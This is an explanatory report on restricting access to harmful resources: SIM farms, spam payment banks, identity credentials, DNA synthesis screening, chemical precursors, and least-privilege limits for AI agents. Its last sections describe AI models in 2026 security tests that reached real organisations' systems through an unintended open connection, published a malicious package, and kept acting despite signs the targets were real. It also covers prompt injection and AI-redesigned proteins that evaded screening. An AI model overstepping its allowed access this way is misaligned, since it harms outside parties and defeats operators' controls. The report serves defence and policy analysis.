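The UK's ban on SIM farms became law in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026 and was due to take effect six months later. *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, as saying in early November that the ban was in force. The University of Cambridge says the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms in April 2025, but the ban was then still part of a bill.

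The Act makes it an offence to possess a SIM farm without a good reason, or to supply one without adequate checks on the buyer. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* (2025), the maximum penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Some businesses use SIM farms legitimately, and the government published guidance on this in July 2026.

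The first reported success was against scam texts. VodafoneThree, a mobile operator, developed a way to spot suspected SIM farms on its network and passed the information to the police, who made eight arrests and recovered the details of more than a million payment cards that people had given to phishers. The operator's detection method probably contributed more to this than the ban, which had only just begun, but a ban on possession should make it easier for police to act on such tips before anyone can prove fraud.

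The ban's effect on the market in verification codes is less clear. British policy is aimed mainly at SIM farms that send texts, whereas vendors of codes need farms that receive them. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026), for instance, requires operators to limit how many messages a pay-as-you-go SIM can send. A SIM card can receive codes for 300 platforms without sending any messages, so the limit restricts a phone number's use as an actuator but not its use as a resource.

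Vendors could also supply British codes by running British SIM cards abroad through roaming, switching to virtual numbers, or using eSIMs, which are built into a device and need no physical card. The Act lets ministers extend the ban to other technologies. Comms Council UK (2026) reports that in a January 2026 debate, Lord Hanson resisted an amendment, arguing that physical SIM farms were the most immediate and proven risk. By May the mobile industry had a working group on eSIMs, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

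The government may struggle to tell whether the ban works. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews official impact assessments, rated the plans for monitoring the ban and three other measures in the bill "very weak" and asked for specific indicators of success. The Cambridge index could serve as one, and its developers have suggested using it this way. If the ban works, British codes should become scarcer and more expensive compared with those of similar countries. But even if the average price tripled, 10,000 British accounts would cost only $3,000.

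### Following the money behind spam

A vendor can replace a lost SIM card for a few dollars. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for something that spammers could not replace so easily. They collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and used software to visit the websites. They focused on shops selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programmes, which handle payment and delivery and pay spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

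The researchers then made over 100 purchases from these programmes and used the card records to identify the bank that collected the money for the seller. One purchase began with an email advertising Viagra. Someone had registered the shop's domain in Russia nine days earlier. The computer that directed visitors to the site was in China, the site was in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

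The researchers obtained records that named the bank for 76 purchases, and only 13 banks appeared in them. After weighting the results by each programme's spam volume, they found that three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of the goods.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains, which might seem to make it a good target. But spammers could easily have gone elsewhere, and the researchers' case for targeting banks rests on how hard each resource was to replace:

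| Resource | Alternatives in 2010 | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 |
| Web server | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers | $5 to $200 per thousand hacked computers |
| Bank account for card payments | Few banks willing to take such sellers | At least five days, plus set-up fees |

Only Visa and Mastercard had enough cardholders in Western countries to reach most of the spammers' customers, so the sellers needed a bank in one of these networks. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes still used the same bank. Most of those that had switched used another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

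Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. If a seller switched banks, investigators could identify the new one with a test purchase, probably faster than the seller could find another. Sellers labelled most of their transactions correctly as drugs or software, perhaps because Visa fined banks for false labels. These labels would have made the payments easy to block at first, but blocking would have given sellers more reason to mislabel them.

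In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed a campaign by companies whose products the spammers were counterfeiting. These companies made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which pressed the sellers' banks to close the accounts. Where the complaints were persistent, sellers found it hard to keep taking cards, and some gave up. Others changed banks or screened out test buyers, which also lost them genuine sales. The campaign suggests that payment was a bottleneck for these shops, but that exploiting it required continued enforcement.

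Card payments were a bottleneck because the shops had willing customers who wanted to pay by card. A phisher who tricks a clerk into making a bank transfer doesn't need a merchant account with Visa, and a propagandist may not need to collect money at all. Both may need to buy verification codes, so in principle one could disrupt payments to the vendors of those codes instead. COTSI's traffic figures from 2023 suggest a concentrated market, with three of the 17 vendors receiving about three quarters of the visits. But many vendors use Russian and Chinese payment systems, over which Western card networks have little influence.

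The 2026 Act lets British police seek court orders to suspend domains and internet addresses that criminals use, a resource that spammers found easy to replace. The Home Office expects this to help mainly abroad, where the National Crime Agency estimates that it can't act in 10 to 40 cases a year because it lacks such an order. The orders may well interrupt serious crimes, but *Click Trajectories* gives little reason to expect that they would keep a determined spammer offline for long.

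### What identity checks cost honest people

Governments could require identification for every SIM card, or platforms could require it for every account. The British government plans to ask for evidence on "proportionate measures to reduce anonymity" in communications, according to ISPA, a trade association for internet providers. Dek and colleagues favour making SIM cards harder to buy and register, as long as this doesn't sacrifice too much privacy.

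That condition is difficult to meet because a company that checks identities usually ends up with a record of who owns which number or account, and criminals can steal that record. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify their users' identities. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's services. The next year the country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement, finding that it had not noticeably reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign sites.

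Identity checks discourage anonymous speech even if nobody steals the records. A whistleblower or dissident may stay silent if an official can look up their name. Some people also have good reasons to buy verification codes, and Malaysiakini mentions getting around censorship and doing research with public sources. Supporters of identity checks reply that a platform can let people post under a pseudonym and reveal their names only on a court order. This safeguard depends on people trusting the courts, and they don't in the places where dissidents most need protection.

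Identity checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and others, such as refugees, may have documents that a platform won't accept. A phone number may be their only way to contact relatives or receive money. Companies can accept other evidence, such as a letter from a charity, but each type they add gives criminals another document to forge.

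Criminals can get around identity checks by using stolen documents or paying other people to register. Checking everyone does badly by the Misuse-Use Tradeoff formula because it affects every legitimate user. Platforms could improve the ratio by asking for identification only before risky actions, such as buying political advertising or messaging thousands of strangers.

### Proving that one is a person

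A bank needs to know who its customers are, but a social network trying to stop one person from opening 10,000 accounts needs to know only that they belong to different people. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose a way to prove this without revealing anyone's identity. It could work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
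2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list but never sees the secret one.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves to the platform that it holds the secret key for some entry on the list, without revealing which. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone also combines the secret key with the platform's name to produce a pseudonym. The same platform always gets the same pseudonym, so it can detect a second account, but two platforms can't match theirs to find out that they have the same user.

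The issuer knows who has a credential but not where they use it. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who gets to speak online. Having several issuers slightly weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a platform accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts, and 10,000 accounts would require at least 2,000 people.

People without identity documents would still have difficulty under the scheme, since the issuer has to tell applicants apart. The issuer could use fingerprints or iris scans instead, but many people would object to that more than to showing a passport. A credential also can't prevent its owner from letting an AI agent write all their posts.

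The most serious weakness is that people could sell or lend their credentials. Suppose a broker pays people $20 each for theirs. If the broker used them on only one platform, the credentials for 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, compared with $1,000 for British codes today. But if the broker used the same credentials on 100 platforms, as vendors do with SIM cards, the cost would fall to 20 cents per account. Issuers could make this harder by tying the credential to its owner's phone or periodically asking for a fresh face scan, though either would further reduce privacy. A platform that closed a fake account could also permanently block its pseudonym. The broker would then have to find another person willing to sell, which is harder than buying another SIM card.

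## Synthetic DNA and chemicals that can be made into weapons

People who favour access restrictions often treat the materials for biological and chemical weapons as their strongest case, because an attacker needs particular materials and sometimes few companies sell them. By contrast, an attacker who loses a phone number or an email address can usually switch to another. An AI model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the explanation harms nobody until someone has the materials, equipment and skill to follow it.

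### Skill as a barrier

Only two highly secure sites, one in the US and one in Russia, hold samples of the smallpox virus, but anyone can download its genome. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that companies now make DNA to order, and that scientists have been able to build viruses from synthetic DNA since 2002. Stewart argues that expertise has therefore been the main barrier to making dangerous pathogens in this century, and that AI threatens to remove it.

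Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test how far AI had lowered that barrier (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). They recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave some of them access to mid-2025 AI models. Access made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks, so practical work was still a barrier for beginners, even with AI help.

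The trial's detailed results are less reassuring. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that people with AI did better on 16 of 17 tasks. That looks like more than luck, but the same people did all 17, so a group that happened to be slightly more dexterous could have done better on most of them. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that helped to pay for the trial, wrote the strategy. They bet that the trial will probably be the last study of its kind to find no effect, because AI models have kept improving. If they are right, lack of skill will stop fewer people from making weapons, and prevention will have to rely more on controlling materials.

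### Why DNA and not pipettes

Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 points where someone could interfere with making a biological weapon, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires it, and few firms can make it in long, accurate stretches. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, about 70 percent of them in the US, China and the EU. By contrast, restricting a standard broth for growing bacteria would achieve little, because hobbyists already make their own version using bodybuilding supplements as the protein.

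Suppliers can also learn something about a customer's purpose from an order for DNA, which they can't from an order for a pipette. The DNA sequence may show whether the customer wants part of the smallpox virus or the gene for a fluorescent protein.

Restricting synthetic DNA would not block every route to a biological weapon. The same assessment found that controlling access to live pathogens is comparably important, because someone who already has a pathogen doesn't need to build it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University similarly criticizes the new American rules for concentrating on synthetic DNA and leaving other ways of modifying organisms open.

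### Checking the order and the customer

Leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If the software finds a match, an employee reviews it. Many matches turn out to be harmless.
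3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. It keeps a record and can report suspicious orders to the authorities.

Each check makes up for a weakness in the other. People can have good reasons to use a dangerous sequence. For example, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once built a synthetic Ebola virus to find out more quickly whether treatments worked. And someone who works for a respectable employer may still intend harm.

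Checking sequences is cheap, and suppliers can get free software for it. Checking customers has been more expensive because an employee has to look through publications, affiliations and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which this cost $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7 to 20 percent to the price of a first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent.

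### The law in late 2026

For most of this history suppliers screened only if they chose to. The US government's first guidance, in 2010, was a voluntary "best practice", as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, recount. The position by the end of 2026 was as follows:

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Binding, with full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers |
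| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | Private buyers and sellers too, if Congress closes the gap in the federal policy |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| UK screening guidance of 2024 | Voluntary | Suppliers and users |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software.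 Under the 2024 framework that this policy replaces, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. Researchers who break the new rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

But the policy binds the buyers who are least likely to be terrorists. A private individual without a grant can still order from a supplier that doesn't screen, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that 25 percent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money. The policy will affect attackers mainly if suppliers find it simplest to check everyone. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University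 calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly.

Closing the gap is up to Congress. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill and pass the result early in the next session. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the start of January 2027 lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Legislators in New York and California have also proposed state laws.

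The European proposal is broader. It would have member states audit suppliers and fine those that break the rules up to 5 percent of their annual global revenue. But screening is part of a large biotechnology package, and Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) shows that ministers were still divided over another part in June. New Zealand's screening requirement has stalled because its bill also contains disputed provisions on genetically modified organisms. Britain named mandatory screening a priority in 2025 but still relied on voluntary guidance in October 2026.

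### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. The new American policy requires certified machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The EU's proposal would also require built-in screening, and Britain's voluntary guidance covers these machines too.

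Screening can work even for a DNA synthesizer that its owner keeps offline. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024) describes a system in which the laboratory sends the sequence to a central server. If the server approves the sequence, it issues a digital certificate for that sequence alone, and someone carries the certificate to the synthesizer on a small hardware device. The non-profit SecureDNA has built such a system.

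Gronvall notes that the American policy applies only to new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange machines that laboratories already own but doesn't require them to.

This gap had limited importance in 2024, when the leading machine cost $292,000 and made only short strands. At the time, professional forecasters expected a machine that could make gene-length DNA of 5,000 base pairs by September 2028, with only about 54 such machines sold by 2030. That leaves some time to build controls in before the machines spread, which is far easier than adding them later. But Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update on Sentinel Bio's strategy, that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers.

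### How many suppliers screen, and how well

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening procedures that outsiders can identify. That figure, less than 10 percent, probably understates the share of DNA orders that are screened. Some firms may screen without advertising it, and large firms, which fill more orders, are more likely to screen than small ones. The total also seems to include many makers of short strands, who outnumber makers of gene-length DNA by up to five to one. Stewart writes that most suppliers belong to the consortium, which can't be true if all 700 are counted.

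Firms that do screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In one test, researchers posing as an organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised concern, and nearly all the suppliers shipped them, including most of the consortium members in the sample. Critics disputed the study's methods. IFP says several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, support its general conclusion that screening is not yet good enough to stop a determined person. Outsiders can't check those studies, although publishing them could help people evade screening.

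AI also makes screening harder. Screening software has traditionally looked for similarity to known threats, but AI protein design tools can produce a sequence that looks different and might do the same thing. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the results through the screening software that suppliers use. The software missed many of the redesigned versions. Its makers then updated it, after which it caught most but not all of them.

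How dangerous the missed designs were is uncertain, because a protein that looks right on a computer may not work. Researchers later made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, and these didn't reliably keep their function. IFP concludes that disguise by AI is not yet the most pressing problem, since an attacker who can find a supplier that doesn't screen orders doesn't need to disguise anything.

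That was in June 2026, and by November Monrad and colleagues were more worried. They wrote that many screening procedures may now be inadequate unless updated further, because of what AI agents can do, and that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They are working on ways to screen shorter pieces, but accept that screening could one day become less robust than they had hoped. If that happens, they say, they would put their effort elsewhere.

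### Whether one careless supplier undoes the rest

According to IFP's strategy, screening can help even if some of the 700 suppliers don't do it and an attacker needs only one of them. The strategy uses a model developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which an attacker picks a supplier, may be refused, and then either tries again or stops, perhaps because the supplier has told the police. In the model, screening does almost nothing when few suppliers do it, but the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 or 60 percent take part. The strategy's target is 80 percent participation by 2030.

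A simplified version shows why. Let s be the chance that one order succeeds, which is 1 minus the share of suppliers that screen times the share of dangerous orders they catch. Let q be the chance that a refusal ends the attempt for good. An attacker who picks suppliers at random and keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability:

> s ÷ (s + (1 – s) × q)

Suppose that suppliers who screen catch 90 percent of dangerous orders and that half of all refusals end the attempt.

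| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Each additional ten percentage points of coverage helps more than the previous ten, so 80 percent is not a natural stopping point. IFP calls 80 percent a target rather than a threshold.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that refusals have consequences. If suppliers refuse orders and tell nobody, q is zero and a patient attacker succeeds in every row. This is a good argument for the reporting duties in the American policy.

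The other is that attackers can't tell who screens. If they can, they go to a supplier that doesn't, and only full coverage helps. IFP illustrates the value of uncertainty with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. The comparison supports keeping attackers uncertain, but it doesn't show that low coverage would be enough for DNA, and in IFP's own model it isn't. To preserve the uncertainty, IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen. The American policy may conflict with this advice, because thousands of laboratories have to know which suppliers have certificates.

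### Precursor chemicals

Governments have controlled the ingredients of chemical weapons for much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now binds 193 states. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical, or any precursor (an ingredient used to make one), for use as a weapon. Since the ban turns on purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has thought to list. For routine monitoring, the Convention also sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules:

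| Schedule | Legitimate use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little, mostly research, medicine and protection against weapons | A state may hold at most one tonne in total and may supply only other members |
| 2 | Some commercial use | Firms that handle more than set amounts declare them and admit inspectors; no exports to non-members |
| 3 | Large-scale industrial use | Large producers make declarations and may receive inspectors; exports to non-members require a government's assurance about their use |

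The rules become lighter as legitimate use grows, consistent with the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Each member must also pass laws that bind its own companies and citizens.

Governments also restrict access through export licences. The Australia Group, which now has 43 members, began in 1985 after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made using ingredients from foreign companies. Its members agree to require licences for exports of listed chemicals, organisms and equipment, including DNA synthesisers above a certain capability. IFP's 2024 report notes that the Group can't enforce its guidelines and that export controls don't directly affect sales within a country.

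Two cases show the limits of controlling chemicals. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients through front companies and released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Convention wasn't yet in force, but any supplier can still mistake a front company for an ordinary customer. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on towns in 2018. The schedules don't list chlorine because industry and waterworks use it in enormous quantities. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, but no list of controlled ingredients could have kept a government from getting it.

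Chemical inspectors have one advantage over people who screen DNA orders, because a chemical weapon for an army takes tonnes of material, which inspectors can measure and compare with a factory's records. A pathogen reproduces, so suppliers can learn little from the quantity of DNA in an order and have to judge whether the sequence itself is dangerous.

### Costs, delays and workarounds

Suppliers that don't screen can be cheaper and faster, and so take customers from those that do. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because the firms that screen pay for protection that everybody shares. Supporters of screening see this as a reason to make it compulsory. The American Enterprise Institute's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that a legal duty would make competition fairer and lower costs through economies of scale. Mehta and Hopkins agree that industry largely wants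 such rules, but warn that large firms may want them partly because small competitors would find them harder to meet. They recommend public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers don't need to build their own systems.

A national law can influence suppliers abroad even though it can't bind them. American buyers account for an estimated 30 to 40 percent of global synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign firms want their business. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Suppliers in poorer countries may not have that incentive. Zakaria and colleagues fear that many of these firms will do nothing if governments demand the most advanced checks from the start, so they suggest beginning with basic ones.

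Some of the burden of screening falls on honest researchers. False alarms delay their orders, and someone who buys from three companies has to pass three separate checks. Esvelt also expects the American policy to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. IFP proposes a shared credential that researchers would earn once and show to every supplier. That should help, but IFP's estimate of $1.18 per customer counts only the supplier's expense, and a week's delay to an urgent experiment can cost a laboratory far more.

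Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst, raises a more basic objection in *Biology Is Technology* (2010). He argues that restricting a useful technology encourages people to find ways around the restriction, such as black markets and home-made equipment. Governments then know less about who is doing what, and the people who might have developed defences face the same obstacles as attackers. Makers of methamphetamine, for example, found other sources after the US government restricted its ingredients. For DNA, the obvious workaround is the benchtop synthesiser, which already appeals to buyers partly because it is fast and private, and delays at mail-order suppliers add to that appeal.

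Supporters can reply that a black market needs customers. Millions of people want methamphetamine, but very few want to start a pandemic, probably too few to sustain an industry. Demand for workarounds would have to come from honest researchers annoyed by the checks, and most of them will have little reason to avoid checks that are quick and cheap, as IFP's strategy requires. This reply seems right about mail-order DNA, but it means that security depends on keeping the checks convenient. A government that added paperwork after each new scare would gradually prove Carlson right. The reply also doesn't answer Carlson's point about states, which can pay for their own equipment whatever the size of the market.

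Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but regards it as one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. IFP largely agrees about the long term. It sees screening as a way to gain time, because even a fast vaccine programme takes years to reach everyone.

### How materials compare with contact details

Synthetic DNA and precursor chemicals meet most of the four premises for restricting access better than staff contact details do, but the margin varies by premise.

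| | Staff contact details | Synthetic DNA | Precursor chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm need it? | It needs some way to reach a person, but not a particular address | Almost always for engineered pathogens, less so for natural ones | Always needs some chemical, but not always a listed one |
| Does the restriction make it scarcer? | Barely, if copies are in circulation | Yes, if most suppliers screen and report | Yes for scheduled chemicals, much less for common ones |
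| Is there a cheap substitute? | Yes: guessing, leaked lists, AI search | Not for most people yet, though benchtop machines may become one | Sometimes, as with chlorine |
| What do honest users lose? | Little behind a login, more if the directory disappears | Some money and time | Little for Schedule 1, potentially a lot for industrial chemicals |

The biggest difference between restricting synthetic DNA and restricting staff contact details is that DNA is scarcer. A supplier that refuses an order keeps the DNA, but a company that removes an address from its website can't recall the copies. The supplier can also assess an order before deciding whether to fill it, whereas the company can't tell why someone is looking up an address in its staff directory.

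DNA and email addresses differ less in how available substitutes are, and that difference could disappear. AI made addresses easy to find within a few years, and better benchtop machines could make DNA similarly easy to get. But manufacturers have sold few of these machines so far, so governments can still decide how new ones will work, a chance nobody had with email addresses.

The two cases are hardest to compare in their effects on honest users. An employer could measure how many phishing emails it avoids by hiding addresses, but nobody can count the pandemics that screening prevents. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. A British cost-benefit analysis cited by IFP estimates that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 of benefit for each £1 spent, or £150 million a year after costs. Screening would still pay for itself if the analysts had overstated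 the benefit threefold. But most of that benefit comes from making a very rare disaster slightly rarer, and the analysts had no past attacks to help them estimate how rare it is.

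## Limiting what an AI system itself can reach

Whoever deploys an AI agent, usually called its operator, can deny it access to resources, much as a DNA supplier can refuse an order. For example, the agent can send emails or run programs only if the operator has connected it to an email account or a computer. The operator can therefore restrict the AI system directly, no matter who is using it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security measures as limits on what AI systems can "access or affect". "Access" corresponds roughly to key resources, and "affect" to actuators.

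### What an agent acts through

Most agents act through some combination of five things, and the operator can grant each of them in a wide or a narrow form.

| Actuator | What it lets an agent do | A narrower form |
|---|---|---|
| Network connection | Read websites and send data to other computers | A list of approved sites, or a stored copy of the web |
| Email account | Write to anyone in the organisation's name | Replies only, or drafts that an employee sends |
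| Code execution | Run any program | A temporary virtual computer with no network connection |
| Credentials | Log in to other systems as a member of staff | A separate account for the agent, with a key that soon expires |
| Money | Buy goods and services | A small prepaid balance and a list of approved sellers |

A network connection is also a resource. Kim and colleagues found that agents that can open web pages retrieve far more contact details than models without web access.

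The combination of items an agent has access to matters more than any single item. An agent that can run code on an isolated computer can damage little except that computer. If it also has an open network connection, it can write its own tools to gain much of the other access listed in the table, for example by opening a free email account. Software can affect distant systems only over some kind of connection, so the network is the closest thing to a bottleneck for agents.

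Under the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the term in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In practice, the rule also means removing a privilege when the job is done. Official guidance has long applied it to software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls applies least privilege to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits AI agents.

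### An agent that answers customer email

Suppose a firm with 2,000 employees uses an agent to answer its customers' emails and has 300 conversations open at any time. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent an ordinary employee's account, which lets it read the staff directory and the whole support mailbox, and write to anyone. But most of its work is reading one email, looking up one order and writing one reply.

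To compare the possible harm, suppose something makes the agent send one phishing email to everyone it can reach. As in the earlier invented example, 0.2 percent of the emails succeed and each success costs $5,000.

| | Employee's account | Replies in any open conversation | Replies only in the conversation it is reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People it can write to | 2,000 staff and any outsider | 300 customers | 1 customer |
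| Expected loss | $20,000 from staff alone | $3,000 | $10 |
| What it can reveal | The directory and all customers' emails | 300 conversations | 1 conversation |

An email from the firm's real support address would pass anti-spoofing checks and would probably fool more people than ordinary phishing does, so all three loss estimates may be too low.

Allowing the agent only to reply to emails removes most of the harm it could do, and restricting it to one conversation at a time removes most of the rest. The second restriction requires the firm to start a new session for each email, with a key that gives access only to that conversation and then expires.

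If the agent replies to everyone the sender copied in, a phisher can get a message to the finance department by adding its addresses. The mail server should therefore send the reply only to the address in the customer's record. The server has to enforce this limit because the agent might not follow an instruction to do so.

Even an agent with the narrowest access can promise a refund that the firm doesn't owe or give dangerous advice about a product. Least privilege only limits where the agent can act, so the quality of its work depends on other measures.

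### Who or what causes the harm

An agent might send those phishing emails for three reasons. A dishonest employee who uses the agent may have told it to. A stranger may have hidden the instruction in a customer's email (prompt injection). Or the agent may have tried, without being asked, to get a colleague's password because it needed one to finish a task.

The most useful limit on a dishonest employee is to give the agent no more access than the person directing it. If the agent can open payroll files and she can't, she can use it to get around the firm's rules. If she can already email all 2,000 colleagues from her own account, narrowing the agent's permissions only slows her down. A cap on the number of emails per hour also helps, but asking her to confirm each action doesn't, because she will confirm it.

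Confirmation is more useful against planted instructions, because the user is then honest and may notice something wrong. But someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to constrain what the system can do with ordinary, predictable code. A good way to constrain the email agent is to give it only the access that the email's sender should have. A customer is entitled to see her own order, so an agent that can open only that order can't show her anything she shouldn't see. If it can also reply only to her, she can't use it to phish anyone else.

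The same limits on recipients and data cap the damage when the agent itself acts harmfully, but the agent may look for ways around them and may be good at it. The operator then has to worry about flaws in the software that enforces the limits, and about services that seem harmless but give access to other systems. Credentials need particular care, because an agent that finds an administrator's password can grant itself any other access.

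### Attackers who run the model themselves

These limits apply only to agents whose tools the operator controls. A spear-phisher who downloads an open-weight model is the operator, and can connect it to as many email accounts as they can get. Even a criminal who pays to use a company's model over the internet often runs the tools on their own computer. The company can refuse the request or close the customer's account, but it can't take away the criminal's email account.

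This gap will matter more as freely available models improve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities OpenAI's models showed in July 2026.

Against such attackers, defenders have to restrict things the attackers don't already hold, such as phone numbers, DNA or access to the victim's systems. Least privilege also helps here, but the potential victim has to apply it. A phisher who takes over the account of a clerk with access only to invoices can't open anything else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists weak access controls among the problems that have persisted for decades. It calls for governments to require everyone from model developers to users to secure the systems they control.

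### What happened when limits failed in 2026

Much of the public evidence about agents that do harm unprompted comes from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran in 2026. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret. The companies remove some of the safeguards used in their public products to find out what the model can do. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave, but they severely test the limits placed on an agent.

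Anthropic meant its models to have no internet access in a set of cybersecurity tests and told them in its prompts that they had none, but the connection was open in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed the open connection. As a result, models that were supposed to attack fictional targets gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

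The open connection went unnoticed for months. In July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were more an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had good reason to believe they were in a simulation. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and now thinks the models recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the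 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour in real systems.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been as isolated as it intended, but it also insists that isolation can only be one of several layers of defence. That is reasonable, since a single mistake by a contractor removed the layer Anthropic had mostly relied on.

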